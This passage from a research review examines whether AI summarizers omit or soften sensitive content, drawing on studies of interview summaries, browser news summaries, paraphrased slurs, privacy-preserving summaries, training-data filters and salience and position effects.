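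The second comparison is closer to a counterfactual test. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that stated the interviewee's actual race and gender, and checked whether the list of core values changed. The story stayed the same, so a consistent change must come from the added sentence. The test may understate the effect of identity, since a model can often infer a person's race or gender from the interview.

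In the first comparison, models changed men's emotional expression more than women's, which surprised the researchers. Summaries made white men's stories more positive, and the two Llama models gave Black men's stories more words associated with strength and control. Llama 3B's summaries of white men were closer in meaning to the interviews than its summaries of Black men and Black women. Llama 8B's summaries of white men were closer than its summaries of white women. Qwen's summaries of Black men were further from the interviews than its summaries of any other group.

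When the prompt stated that the interviewee was a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. Subbiah and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of their significant results are probably due to chance, but one that appears in all three models is less likely to be. They note that many of the differences were small.

Gemma made men's care records sound more negative than women's, whereas the models in this study made white men's life stories sound more positive. These results don't fit a simple rule that models tone down what women say. The studies used different models, texts and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast.

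Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. The table shows the average accuracy ratings, from 1 (includes incorrect details) to 4 (everything correct).

| Model | Women | Men | White interviewees | Black interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.88 |
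| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.92 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 2.71 |

All three models scored lower for men, but results for race varied by model. The readers identified gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men, and racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees. With four men and four women, one or two difficult interviews could account for much of these differences.

The readers' written comments are more relevant to omission. Readers consistently said that the models left out or glossed over emotionally weighty events. Summaries of one interview repeatedly omitted a brother's death, and a summary of another mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. One woman talked in depth about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest safety training as a possible cause.

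The last case is especially striking because the abuse was more than a passing remark, but it is weak evidence of selective omission. A summary of five to seven sentences has to leave out most of a 3,500-word account, and asking how someone finds meaning in life may favor growth and achievement over harm. The researchers discarded ratings of completeness and significant omissions because the readers had thought the summaries covered the whole interview. They also removed comments affected by this misunderstanding, and the complaint about weighty events was still common. There is no count of equally important neutral events that the models left out, and a brother's death is distressing but not stigmatized.

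A summary can also keep a stigmatized fact but omit the context that makes it understandable. One man described doing well at school before he became addicted, and connected the addiction to his family circumstances. A model summarized this as a life that had revolved entirely around addiction. Checking only whether the summary included the sensitive fact would not reveal this omission, although the summary is more stigmatizing than the man's own account.

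### Summaries of what many people said

When a model summarizes comments or interviews from many people, it can leave out a whole group's contributions. Researchers measure this by labeling each person's text with a group, then estimating how likely the summary is to cover it. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses two such scores that Li and colleagues proposed.

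Suppose ten patients comment on a clinic, and four of them have a history of drug use. A summary has a 15% chance of covering each of these four patients' comments and a 30% chance of covering each of the other six. The scores work as follows:

1. The average chance of coverage is (4 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.30) / 10 = 0.24.
2. Patients with a history of drug use are 0.09 below the average, and the others are 0.06 above it.
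3. Equal Coverage is the average size of these two gaps, (0.09 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.075. A score of 0 would mean that the summary covered both groups equally.
4. Coverage Parity combines the gaps from many summaries before measuring their size. If the summary for a second, similar clinic favored patients with a history of drug use by the same amount, the gaps would cancel out and Coverage Parity would be 0.

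In this example both summaries are uneven, so their average Equal Coverage is still 0.075. Coverage Parity better measures whether a model systematically underrepresents one group.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries by several language models tended to under-represent minority positions. Researchers had asked 300 Americans for their views on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. People with unusual opinions aren't necessarily stigmatized, but the finding could still matter for sensitive content. If three people out of a hundred mention abuse, a model might leave it out because few people raised it, as it might with any other rarely mentioned topic.

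The deliberation study found that the order of the texts also affected the summaries, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that speakers in a debate may be under-represented because of when they spoke, regardless of what they said. Summarizing the comments several times, in a different random order each time, would help separate this effect from neglect of a group.

A summary can get a perfect coverage score and still omit some of what a group disclosed. Suppose the four patients complain about waiting times and also say that staff treat them as if they were lying about their pain. A summary that reports only the waiting times could still count as covering all four. Detecting the omission would require a fact-by-fact check.

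## Experiments on distressing, taboo and private text

In Subbiah and colleagues' study of life stories, one summary mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. The model may have softened the event, or any short summary may sound that way. Experiments on news articles, slurs and private records help distinguish these explanations because most of them also measured what happened to milder text.

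### Negative news in AI browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the built-in page summarizers of three web browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, they had each browser summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets using its default summary function.

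A text classification model checked every article and summary, and labeled it negative if the text expressed emotions such as sadness or disgust, insulted someone or was strongly critical. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. The percentages below are averages across the three browsers.

| Measure | Articles that had it | Toned down in summary | Articles without it | Added in summary |
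|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 6,759 | 34.8% | 7,018 | 8.8% |
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% | 5,579 | 2.3% |
| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% | 3,084 | 11.7% |

For anger and fear, "toned down" includes a drop from strong to moderate. The overall totals imply that about half of the angry articles, but only about 13% of the fearful ones, had summaries with none of the emotion left. Edge toned down anger in 73% of angry articles, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%.

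### Why the starting mix matters

Rates like these don't show on their own whether the news becomes calmer overall, because that also depends on how much of it was negative to begin with. Suppose a summarizer has no preference for calm and simply changes the tone of 20% of articles at random, in both directions:

| 100 articles to start with | Negative made neutral | Neutral made negative | Negative summaries |
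|---|---|---|---|
| 90 negative, 10 neutral | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| 50 negative, 50 neutral | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 negative, 90 neutral | 2 | 18 | 26 |

The same tool seems to soften the news when most of it is negative and to sensationalize it when most of it is neutral.

The real browsers toned down negative articles about four times as often as they made neutral ones negative, with an average browser making about 2,350 negative articles neutral and about 620 neutral articles negative. The sample was split almost evenly between the two, so the starting mix can't explain the difference. But if fewer than about 20% of the articles had been negative, the same rates would have produced more negative summaries than negative articles. For fear, the threshold would be about 36%. Most of what people say in a routine medical consultation isn't frightening, so a model with these rates could add fear to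 more notes than it removed fear from.

Xia and colleagues also used paired tests, which compare each summary with its own article. The share of negative texts fell from 49% of articles to between 35% and 38% of summaries, depending on the browser. For negativity they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. About 2,350 changes were from negative to non-negative, and about 620 were the reverse. For anger and fear they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to larger changes, such as from strong to absent. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

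A significant paired test doesn't prove that a tool is biased toward calm text. In the first row of the invented example, 18 articles change one way and 2 the other, so McNemar's statistic is (18 − 2)² / 20 = 12.8. This is highly significant, even though the tool changes negative and neutral articles at the same rate. The test shows that the total changed, but detecting a bias in one direction requires comparing the two rates.

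Labeling errors also complicate these results. The automatic labels agreed with a human annotator's 85% of the time for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. The sample was evenly split on negativity, so random errors would create about as many false changes in each direction and can't account for the negativity result. The fear result is less certain. More than three quarters of the articles contained fear, so a fair number of the "no fear" labels were probably wrong. If GPT-5.2 mislabeled an article "no fear" but labeled its summary correctly, the browser would seem to have added fear that was already in the article.

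### Whether the summaries lost facts or only tone

The accuracy results don't show whether the models omitted sensitive content, because they measure only whether the article supports what a summary says. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check each sentence of each summary against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the other 14.7% couldn't be verified from it. If an article reported that a gunman killed three children and that the mayor had promised more patrols, a summary that mentioned only the mayor's promise would still score 100%.

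The most direct evidence of lost facts comes from summaries that were more distressing than the original articles. Xia and colleagues read 159 neutral articles for which all three browsers had produced negative summaries. The summaries had condensed the criticism and mostly dropped the mitigating context. The researchers also read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers. One of these articles began by saying that a fire was under control and then described how it started, while the summaries put the outbreak first. The researchers didn't report a similar reading of articles whose summaries were calmer, so it isn't clear whether those summaries omitted distressing facts or just described them less emotionally.

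The browsers also toned down praise, which is fairly good evidence that they weren't avoiding negative content in particular. The table shows how often they made coverage of each party more neutral.

| Party | Favorable articles made more neutral | Unfavorable articles made more neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| Republicans | 41.2% | 22.6% |

The browsers' summaries did not weaken criticism more than praise, so this result does not point to an aversion to negative content. Based on a small sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that praise often lies in framing and selective quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism is often the substance of the article. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that summaries keep negative facts when the article is about them.

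The summaries were also less engaging than the original for 78.0% of the most engaging articles, and more impersonal for 72.7% of articles with a personal tone. Anger and fear were more likely to drop from article to summary when the article was longer, even after adjustment for topic, outlet and browser. This would be expected if short summaries left out a long article's few heated passages. A human editor cutting the same article to a paragraph might remove just as much anger, but the study has no human summaries for comparison.

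Results for distressing topics are mixed. Negative articles about crime, guns, the war in Ukraine and conflict in the Middle East were more likely to get neutral summaries than negative articles in a miscellaneous category that included sports and airlines. Yet in crime coverage, the browsers' summaries added fear for 18% of the articles without it and reduced it for only 17% of those that had it. If the browsers were avoiding frightening subjects, crime coverage is one of the places where that should have been clearest.

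Refusals could have removed some of the most relevant articles from the data. Xia and colleagues dropped two outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. They also kept only articles that all three browsers had summarized. But that left 14,365 of the 15,000 sampled articles, and many of the rest failed for technical reasons, so refusals over distressing content can't have been common.

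### Slurs and obscene words

Paraphrasing is a cleaner test than summarizing of whether a model softens language, because a paraphrase, unlike a summary, isn't supposed to leave anything out. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 599 expressions, many of them racist, homophobic, transphobic or misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained them. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each sentence three times and gave it no other instructions, such as what tone to use.

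Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale, without knowing which were which.

| Level of original sentence | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| 2. Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| 3. Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| 4. Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal. Inconsistent ratings would produce some of this shift, because taboo sentences can only move down the scale and polite ones can only move up. But taboo sentences fell about ten times as much as polite ones rose, a difference much too large to be an artifact of the scale.

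GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about 1 in 300. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all the softening of offensive text.

A model can remove stigmatizing language and keep the sensitive content, as a doctor would want in a medical note. One original sentence contained a greeting with a homophobic slur, followed by a crudely worded question about whether receiving oral sex carries a risk of HIV. All three of the model's paraphrases dropped the slur but were still questions about HIV and oral sex.

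But removing an offensive word sometimes removes a fact. If a man tells the police that his attacker shouted a homophobic slur, a summary that says the attacker "insulted him" omits evidence of a hate crime. Ferrara and colleagues rated how offensive each sentence was but did not check which facts the paraphrases kept, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It also lacks paraphrases by people for comparison, and many people would avoid repeating a slur too. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

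The experiment also gives a reason to distrust language models as judges of softening. Ferrara and colleagues asked six small open models to place the same sentences on the scale, and the best model matched the linguists on only 52% of them. The models' estimates of the average drop for taboo sentences ranged from 0.60 to 2.33 levels, compared with the linguists' 1.70. A study relying on one of these models could therefore have found slight or drastic softening in the same paraphrases, depending on the model.

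### Replies, continuations and edits

Emotional text also tends to become calmer when a model replies to it or continues it. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave about 23,000 Twitter and Reddit posts and comments on climate change to four models: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a continuation, they told the model to imagine it was the author and expand the text. For a reply, they gave it the post with no instructions.

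When Gemma replied to emotional Reddit comments, more than half of its replies were neutral, whatever the original emotion. When it continued the comments instead, it preserved more of the emotion. Its continuations stayed angry for 34% of angry comments and fearful for 38% of fearful ones, but joyful for only 10% of joyful ones. If Gemma were averse to negative emotion, it should have preserved joy more often than anger or fear.

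Xu and colleagues report findings on anger that are hard to reconcile. The models' text was generally less intense than the posts, including in anger, but a larger share of it was angry. These could both be true because, as with news, the change in share depends on the mix of emotions in the original text. Suppose 10% of posts are furious. If a model's text is angry for a third of those posts and mildly irritated for 15% of the rest, the share of angry text rises to about 17%, while the average intensity of anger may fall.

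These results are only weak evidence about summaries. Someone who answers a furious post calmly hasn't omitted anything, because a reply isn't meant to report what the post said.

Editing can have the opposite effect and add emotional words. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after an expert gave them feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then counted words that a standard list links to particular emotions. The models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%.

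Different tasks probably explain part of the contrast with news. Summarizing an article requires cutting text, while improving a persuasive essay can call for stronger language. Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters. They used the same models, posts and classifier to compare continuations with replies, and found that anger and fear were generally stronger in the continuations.

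But the studies also measured different things. Xia and colleagues judged the tone of a whole text, whereas the editing experiment used a word list, which counts "accident" as negative however calmly the sentence uses it. The models in that experiment cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. Replacing phrases like "I think it would" with descriptive words makes room for more words on the list, so part of the increase may come from denser prose rather than stronger feeling.

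The word counts could be misleading, because an edited essay can gain emotional words overall and still become vaguer about its most distressing fact. One student had mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber", which GPT-5-mini changed to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new version still mentions a death, but it omits the woman and no longer suggests that the car was to blame. The model also replaced the student's list of objections to self-driving cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect.

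Abdulhai and colleagues also found a shift toward neutrality when they asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who had GPT-4o-mini generate much of the text were 68.9% more likely to take no side than essays by people without access to a model. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have used it more.

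Models may push text toward whatever tone is usual for the task, which would make a mild student essay more emotional and a furious article less so. Someone could test this by having one model summarize, paraphrase, edit and continue the same accounts of distressing events, then scoring all the results on the same scale, but none of these studies did.

### Names and other private details

If models had a strong general tendency to remove sensitive material, they should easily remove private details when told to. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Aletras and Ma, 2025) tested six models on hospital records and refugee cases. The records were already anonymous, so the researchers had GPT-4o insert invented names, dates, places and other personal details. They told each model to summarize the document without revealing the person's name, age or gender, or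 any dates or locations.

Two doctors wrote privacy-protecting summaries of 74 of the hospital records as a human baseline. They revealed gender at a rate of 4% and almost nothing else. The rate for gender was 8% for GPT-4o, 16.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and 26.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, mainly because the summaries used words like "she". None of the three models revealed dates, names or race at a rate above 2%.

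These rates may be too low, because the automatic check missed some pronouns. But when people read 100 summaries from each of two of the most private systems, they found leaked details in only five from a version of Llama that the researchers had trained for the task, and in none from DeepSeek-Chat.

In one failure, DeepSeek-Chat ended its summary of a refugee case with a list of the private details it had removed, including the person's first name and age (94).

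The leaks are weak evidence against a general tendency to remove anything personal. Writers often reveal gender just by using pronouns, and most people aren't ashamed of their gender or date of birth, so a model could easily leak a patient's gender and still omit her addiction.

In one example, a DeepSeek-Chat summary of a hospital record said that the patient was a retired engineer who drank occasionally, and gave the illnesses of both parents. The prompt hadn't listed occupation, drinking or family history among the details to withhold. One reviewer of the summaries thought that the parents' illnesses could help identify the patient and should have been left out. The model seems to have followed the prompt's list without extending it to other sensitive details. This is consistent with the model having no general tendency to censor, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and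 occasional drinking carries little stigma.

Hughes and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries mostly by their similarity to reference texts. Such a score might barely change if an instruction to protect privacy caused a model to omit a patient's drug use along with his name. A stronger test, which they didn't run, would count how many diagnoses of depression, addiction and similar conditions appear in ordinary summaries and in private summaries of the same records.

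### What instructions can change

These experiments suggest that instructions help, but not reliably, so a hospital or newspaper that asks for fuller summaries may not always get them. In the privacy experiments, one of the most effective ways to reduce leakage of private details was to have the model write a summary and then remove those details in a separate step. Having the model first answer questions about which private details the document contained was less effective. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested, leakage was more than 15 percentage points higher with the questions than with the two-step method, perhaps because listing the details made them more likely to reappear.

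Models can change a text substantially even when told to edit it lightly. In some tests, Abdulhai and colleagues told models to make only necessary corrections, but the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives. In another test, they told Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar in a student's essay, which argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. The edited version said that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. Specific guidance seems to work better, since the emotional shifts were smaller when the models had the expert's feedback on the essay.

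Browsers' hidden instructions may also affect their summaries. Edge usually opened its summaries by calling them clear and concise, but in 3.5% of cases it used "neutral" instead of "concise". It did this for 6.6% of articles favorable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favorable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues couldn't inspect the instructions, so they couldn't tell whether these caused the difference.

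None of these five studies told a model to preserve the emotion in a text it was summarizing. Such an instruction might reduce softening, but it could also make a model exaggerate, so a test would have to count added distress, lost distress and the facts kept. For example, a model asked to preserve emotion could describe the patient with the painful knee as "very frightened and upset about her home life" without mentioning the violence. The doctor needs the sentence "Partner has hit her twice this month", which contains no emotional language.

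## Explanations from training data and from what models treat as important

A model that writes up the knee consultation might leave out the violence because it learned from texts, including medical notes, that rarely mention such things. It might also leave it out because the violence takes up one sentence at the end of a conversation about a knee, and the model drops most remarks like that. The second explanation concerns salience, the priority a model gives each fact.

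The two explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Test | If training data is the cause | If salience is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the violence with an equally important neutral fact, such as fainting | The model keeps the fainting more often, provided the texts it learned from do | The model drops both equally often |
| Have the patient mention the violence early and repeat it | The model still often drops it | The model usually keeps it |
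| Test the model before post-training | It already omits sensitive facts more often than neutral ones | It omits both equally often |

The two explanations overlap because a model learns from training what to treat as important. This section therefore limits the salience explanation to facts that a model drops because they are brief, appear late in the text, are stated indirectly or are off the main topic, whatever their content.

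The third test is to compare models before and after post-training. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) did this for models from eight families. They asked each model for solutions to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer would mention each of 48 topics. Researchers could do the same with disclosures in summaries. However, a model without post-training doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they would probably have to give it a few transcripts with finished notes as examples, and those notes would show it what to leave out. The test would also miss habits that a company's scribe learned later from training on clinical notes.

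### What filters remove from training text

Models learn largely from web pages, which developers usually filter first to remove hateful, sexual or otherwise unwanted text. If the filters removed most frank writing about drugs, sex or abuse, a model might learn that such subjects rarely come up.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, focusing on sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. Two of the filters are word lists, and two are classifiers that detect toxic or abusive text. The researchers also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a deployed language model's inputs and outputs. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

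| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms (filter) | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| List of slurs (filter) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 20.5 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| HateBERT classifier (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
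| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |

Only the filter based on a list of sexual terms flagged transgender people and women much more often. A word list can't distinguish pornography from sex education, and Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such lists remove harmless text by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers.

These percentages are far too high to be typical of the web. The researchers say they come from sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That can't be quite right, since the four filters' rates for each group would then add up to at least 100%, and those for cisgender people add up to only 77%. Still, the sample clearly contains an unusually large amount of flagged text. The figures roughly indicate which groups the systems flag more often, but not how much text about each group a developer would remove. The list of sexual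 terms flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% suggests that many of these sentences came from similar pages, perhaps pornographic ones, so nationality may not be why they were flagged.

The systems often disagreed. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The list of sexual terms agreed moderately with two of the guardrails, and the other three filters agreed only weakly with any of them. The content missing from a model's training text therefore depends heavily on which filter the developer chose.

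Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 of the sentences. They decided whether each should be removed and could also describe the harm of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. These rates may not apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions (a kappa of 0.46).

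Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information (76 sentences). They wanted to keep another 16 as first-person testimony. The table shows four of the sentences about health, drugs and sex work.

| Subject of the sentence | Filters that flagged it | Guardrails | A student's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors examine a wart | One of four | One called it controversial | Keep, because people with warts need the information |
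| Cannabis gummies for sale | None | Two called it unsafe, one controversial | Remove, because it may encourage drug use |
| Escorts for hire in Hyderabad | None | All three called it unsafe | Keep, because sex workers could feel unrepresented |
| Sexual performances by webcam | None | All three called it unsafe | Remove, because it treats sex workers as objects |

The filters let through all three sentences about drugs and sex work and removed only the one about a wart. Four examples prove little, but they don't suggest that filters consistently remove sensitive subjects.

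Even if a filter removed every page about domestic violence from the training data, it would not follow that the model omits violence from summaries. The model receives the transcript as input, so it doesn't need to have learned anything about the patient in training. Filtering would matter only if it changed how the model interprets the transcript or which parts it treats as important, which could happen. Stranisci and colleagues cite research on filtering to argue that removing medical text would weaken a model's medical abilities. Similarly, a model trained on little frank writing about drugs might not connect "I'm using again" with heroin.

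The audit didn't involve training a model or summarizing anything, so it can't show whether filtering training data leads models to omit sensitive content from summaries. A direct test would train one model on a set of web pages and another on a filtered version of the same set, then compare how often each model's summaries omit sensitive and neutral facts.

### Notes written for billing

Medical notes are more likely than filtered web pages to teach models to summarize badly, because the notes are examples of summarizing. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* argues that clinicians increasingly write notes to record biological detail and justify payment, so models that learn from them put disease ahead of patients' worries, preferences and circumstances.

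Training on pairs of transcripts and notes could teach a model to omit things. Suppose a patient describes her partner's violence and the doctor's note leaves it out. Training on that pair makes the model more likely to produce the doctor's version and less likely to produce one that includes the violence. After thousands of similar pairs, the model might leave out violence whenever it isn't the reason for the visit. Notes without transcripts would teach this less directly, because they don't include what the doctor left out.

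The framework's developers measured omissions but did not test whether billing notes caused them. Five small open models summarized 72 real consultations about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, using a prompt based on the developers' guidelines for patient-centered summaries. The transcripts contained an average of 3.6 kinds of patient-centered information, such as daily routines, family support, and stressful events. The best model's summaries contained an average of 0.8, and 35 of its 72 summaries contained none. Reviewers compared that model's summaries with human-written ones on a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favored the human version. The model averaged −4.0 for patient-centeredness but only −0.6 for completeness.

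That gap is large, but clinical notes are unlikely to have caused it, because the researchers state that none of the five models learned from summaries in health records before the experiment. They suggest the models may have picked up similar habits from other biomedical text, but this is untested. Patient-centered information also includes neutral facts, such as a patient's daily routine. If the models dropped these as readily as they dropped grief or depression, low salience would explain the results at least as well. The researchers didn't report neutral and sensitive information separately.

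Billing gives clinicians a reason to record some sensitive facts, because depression and alcohol dependence have their own diagnosis codes. Billing habits would therefore better explain a note that keeps "alcohol use disorder" but drops the patient's account of why she drinks than one that omits both. The argument also assumes that clinicians' notes are mostly biomedical. The notes of US veterans' doctors described earlier don't clearly fit that assumption, since they covered the psychosocial issues that patients raised at least as often as the biomedical ones.

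In September 2026, Lucas Seuren and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh published a review that reached a similar view. According to the university's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*, AI summaries tend to put clinical information ahead of patients' stories and experiences of illness. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a suspected link with billing. Many scribes rely on models from large US companies, and these models may carry over American habits of writing notes for insurers.

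The review shows that this concern is widespread, but it adds little evidence about the cause. Of the 27 articles it covered, 13 were empirical, and as epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) points out, its analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. Outside researchers also can't check what the companies' models were trained on. They could still test the idea by training one copy of an open model on notes from a country that uses them to justify insurance payments and another on notes from a country that doesn't, then having both copies summarize the same consultations.

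### What survives when summaries get shorter

Researchers can measure salience by shortening a summary step by step and recording what disappears first. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, did this with 13 models and four kinds of text: abstracts of medical trials, sections of computing papers, sections of astrophysics papers, and transcripts of meetings. Their method works as follows:

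1. A model summarizes each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.
2. GPT-4o writes questions that most documents of that kind answer, such as which condition a trial treated. The researchers merge questions that ask the same thing.
3. Another model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into separate claims.
4. A checking model works out what share of those claims each summary contains.

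In the knee consultation, the answer to "Is the patient safe at home?" might contain three claims: her partner has hit her, it happened twice this month, and she is afraid to go home. A 50-word summary that mentions only the first claim would score 1/3, and a 20-word summary that mentions none would score 0. The shorter the summaries that still include an answer, the more salient that answer is.

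Summaries of medical trials included the condition and the focus of the study even at 10 words, but mostly left out the study design and the statistical significance of the results unless they ran to 100 words or more. The trial abstracts averaged 290 words, yet even GPT-4o's 200-word summaries contained on average only 81% of the claims behind each answer.

When a model summarized the same text again, it mostly kept the same claims, and its ranking of the questions by salience barely changed. An omission caused by low salience would therefore recur across runs, even though sensitivity did not cause it.

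The models' summaries did not match experts' priorities very well. Trienes and colleagues had 18 experts rate the importance of each question, and the correlation between these ratings and what the models kept was 0.24 on average and 0.35 for the closest model. A baseline that chose text at random scored 0.22. Experts also disagreed among themselves, especially about astrophysics, but on some questions they clearly differed from the models. Three physicians all rated a trial's significant statistical results 5 out of 5, whereas the models included them at a rate equivalent to 2.5.

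The models rated the same question 4.0 when the researchers asked them directly. Across all the questions, the models' ratings only weakly to moderately predicted what they kept. A hospital that asks a model whether domestic violence is important enough for a medical note would therefore learn little about whether the model will include it.

Models also retained some uncommon topics. Only 26% of the trial abstracts gave information about adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently included it. This is some evidence against the idea that models drop whatever is rare in a given kind of text. But readers expect a trial report to cover adverse effects more than they expect a knee consultation to cover violence, which is also rare in its setting. The result also concerns topics that few documents raise, not topics that a single document rarely mentions.

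The researchers did not test medical consultations or compare sensitive facts with neutral ones, but their method would work for both. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) adapts it to measure which arguments models treat as important when answering questions on contested topics.

The knee consultation would work well as a test case. The complete summary in the original example is 31 words long. With a 20-word limit, a model could keep either the knee pain, the naproxen and the drinking, or the knee pain and the violence, since each combination takes exactly 20 words. A researcher could run the model many times on this consultation and on a version with a fainting spell in place of the violence. If the model dropped the naproxen and the drinking to fit the fainting but not to fit the violence, it would be treating the violence as less important than the fainting.

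### Where a fact comes in the text

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) showed that models often miss important facts when less important text surrounds them. They had eight small open models summarize 1,049 legal opinions. Sentences that state the legal issue, the reasoning or the conclusion make up only 7.7% of the opinions but about two thirds of the summaries written by people. The best model covered about 72% of the important facts in these sentences, while the human summaries covered 98%. Depending on the model, the generated summaries left out 28% to 47% of the facts and misstated 3% to 6%.

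The models came much closer to human summaries on 40 scientific articles, where sentences that make or support an argument account for 74% of the text, than they did on legal opinions. The best model covered about 80% of the important facts in the articles, compared with 81% to 84% for people. Legal opinions and scientific articles differ in other ways too, but the comparison fits the idea that models lose important facts when those facts are a small share of the text. A single sentence about violence would also be a small share, probably about 1% of a consultation.

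The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the legal opinions, while the human summaries showed no fixed pattern. The models tended to cover fewer of the important passages when those passages came later on average, but the correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.21 on the full set of opinions).

Elaraby and Litman found that models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even after controlling for length and position. A model can therefore favor one kind of content over another for reasons other than these two factors. Researchers could use the same controls to test whether models disfavor sensitive content.

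Position effects also occur in medical records. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, analyzed how well six models answered questions about patients' records, which averaged about 78,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20% to 30% of the way through the record, and lowest, at 37.6%, when it lay 70% to 80% of the way through. This gap exaggerates the effect of position, because the best and worst of ten groups would differ by chance even if position made no difference. Accuracy for the middle 40% of the record was 43.2%, only 2 points lower than for the rest.

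Basu found a somewhat weaker effect for diagnoses and social circumstances than for medications and laboratory results. This is mildly reassuring because many sensitive facts are diagnoses or social circumstances. However, the study tested models from around 2023 on answering questions, not on selecting what to include in a summary.

The effect of position on summaries seems to be small on average. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries of product reviews and news interviews were to the beginning, middle and end of the source. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end.

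Position effects may come partly from training, so finding one does not rule out a role for training data. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that models took little of their supporting evidence from the middle of long documents. Training them on documents whose parts had been shuffled could reduce this imbalance, but could also somewhat lower the quality of the evidence they cited.

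### A remark on the way out

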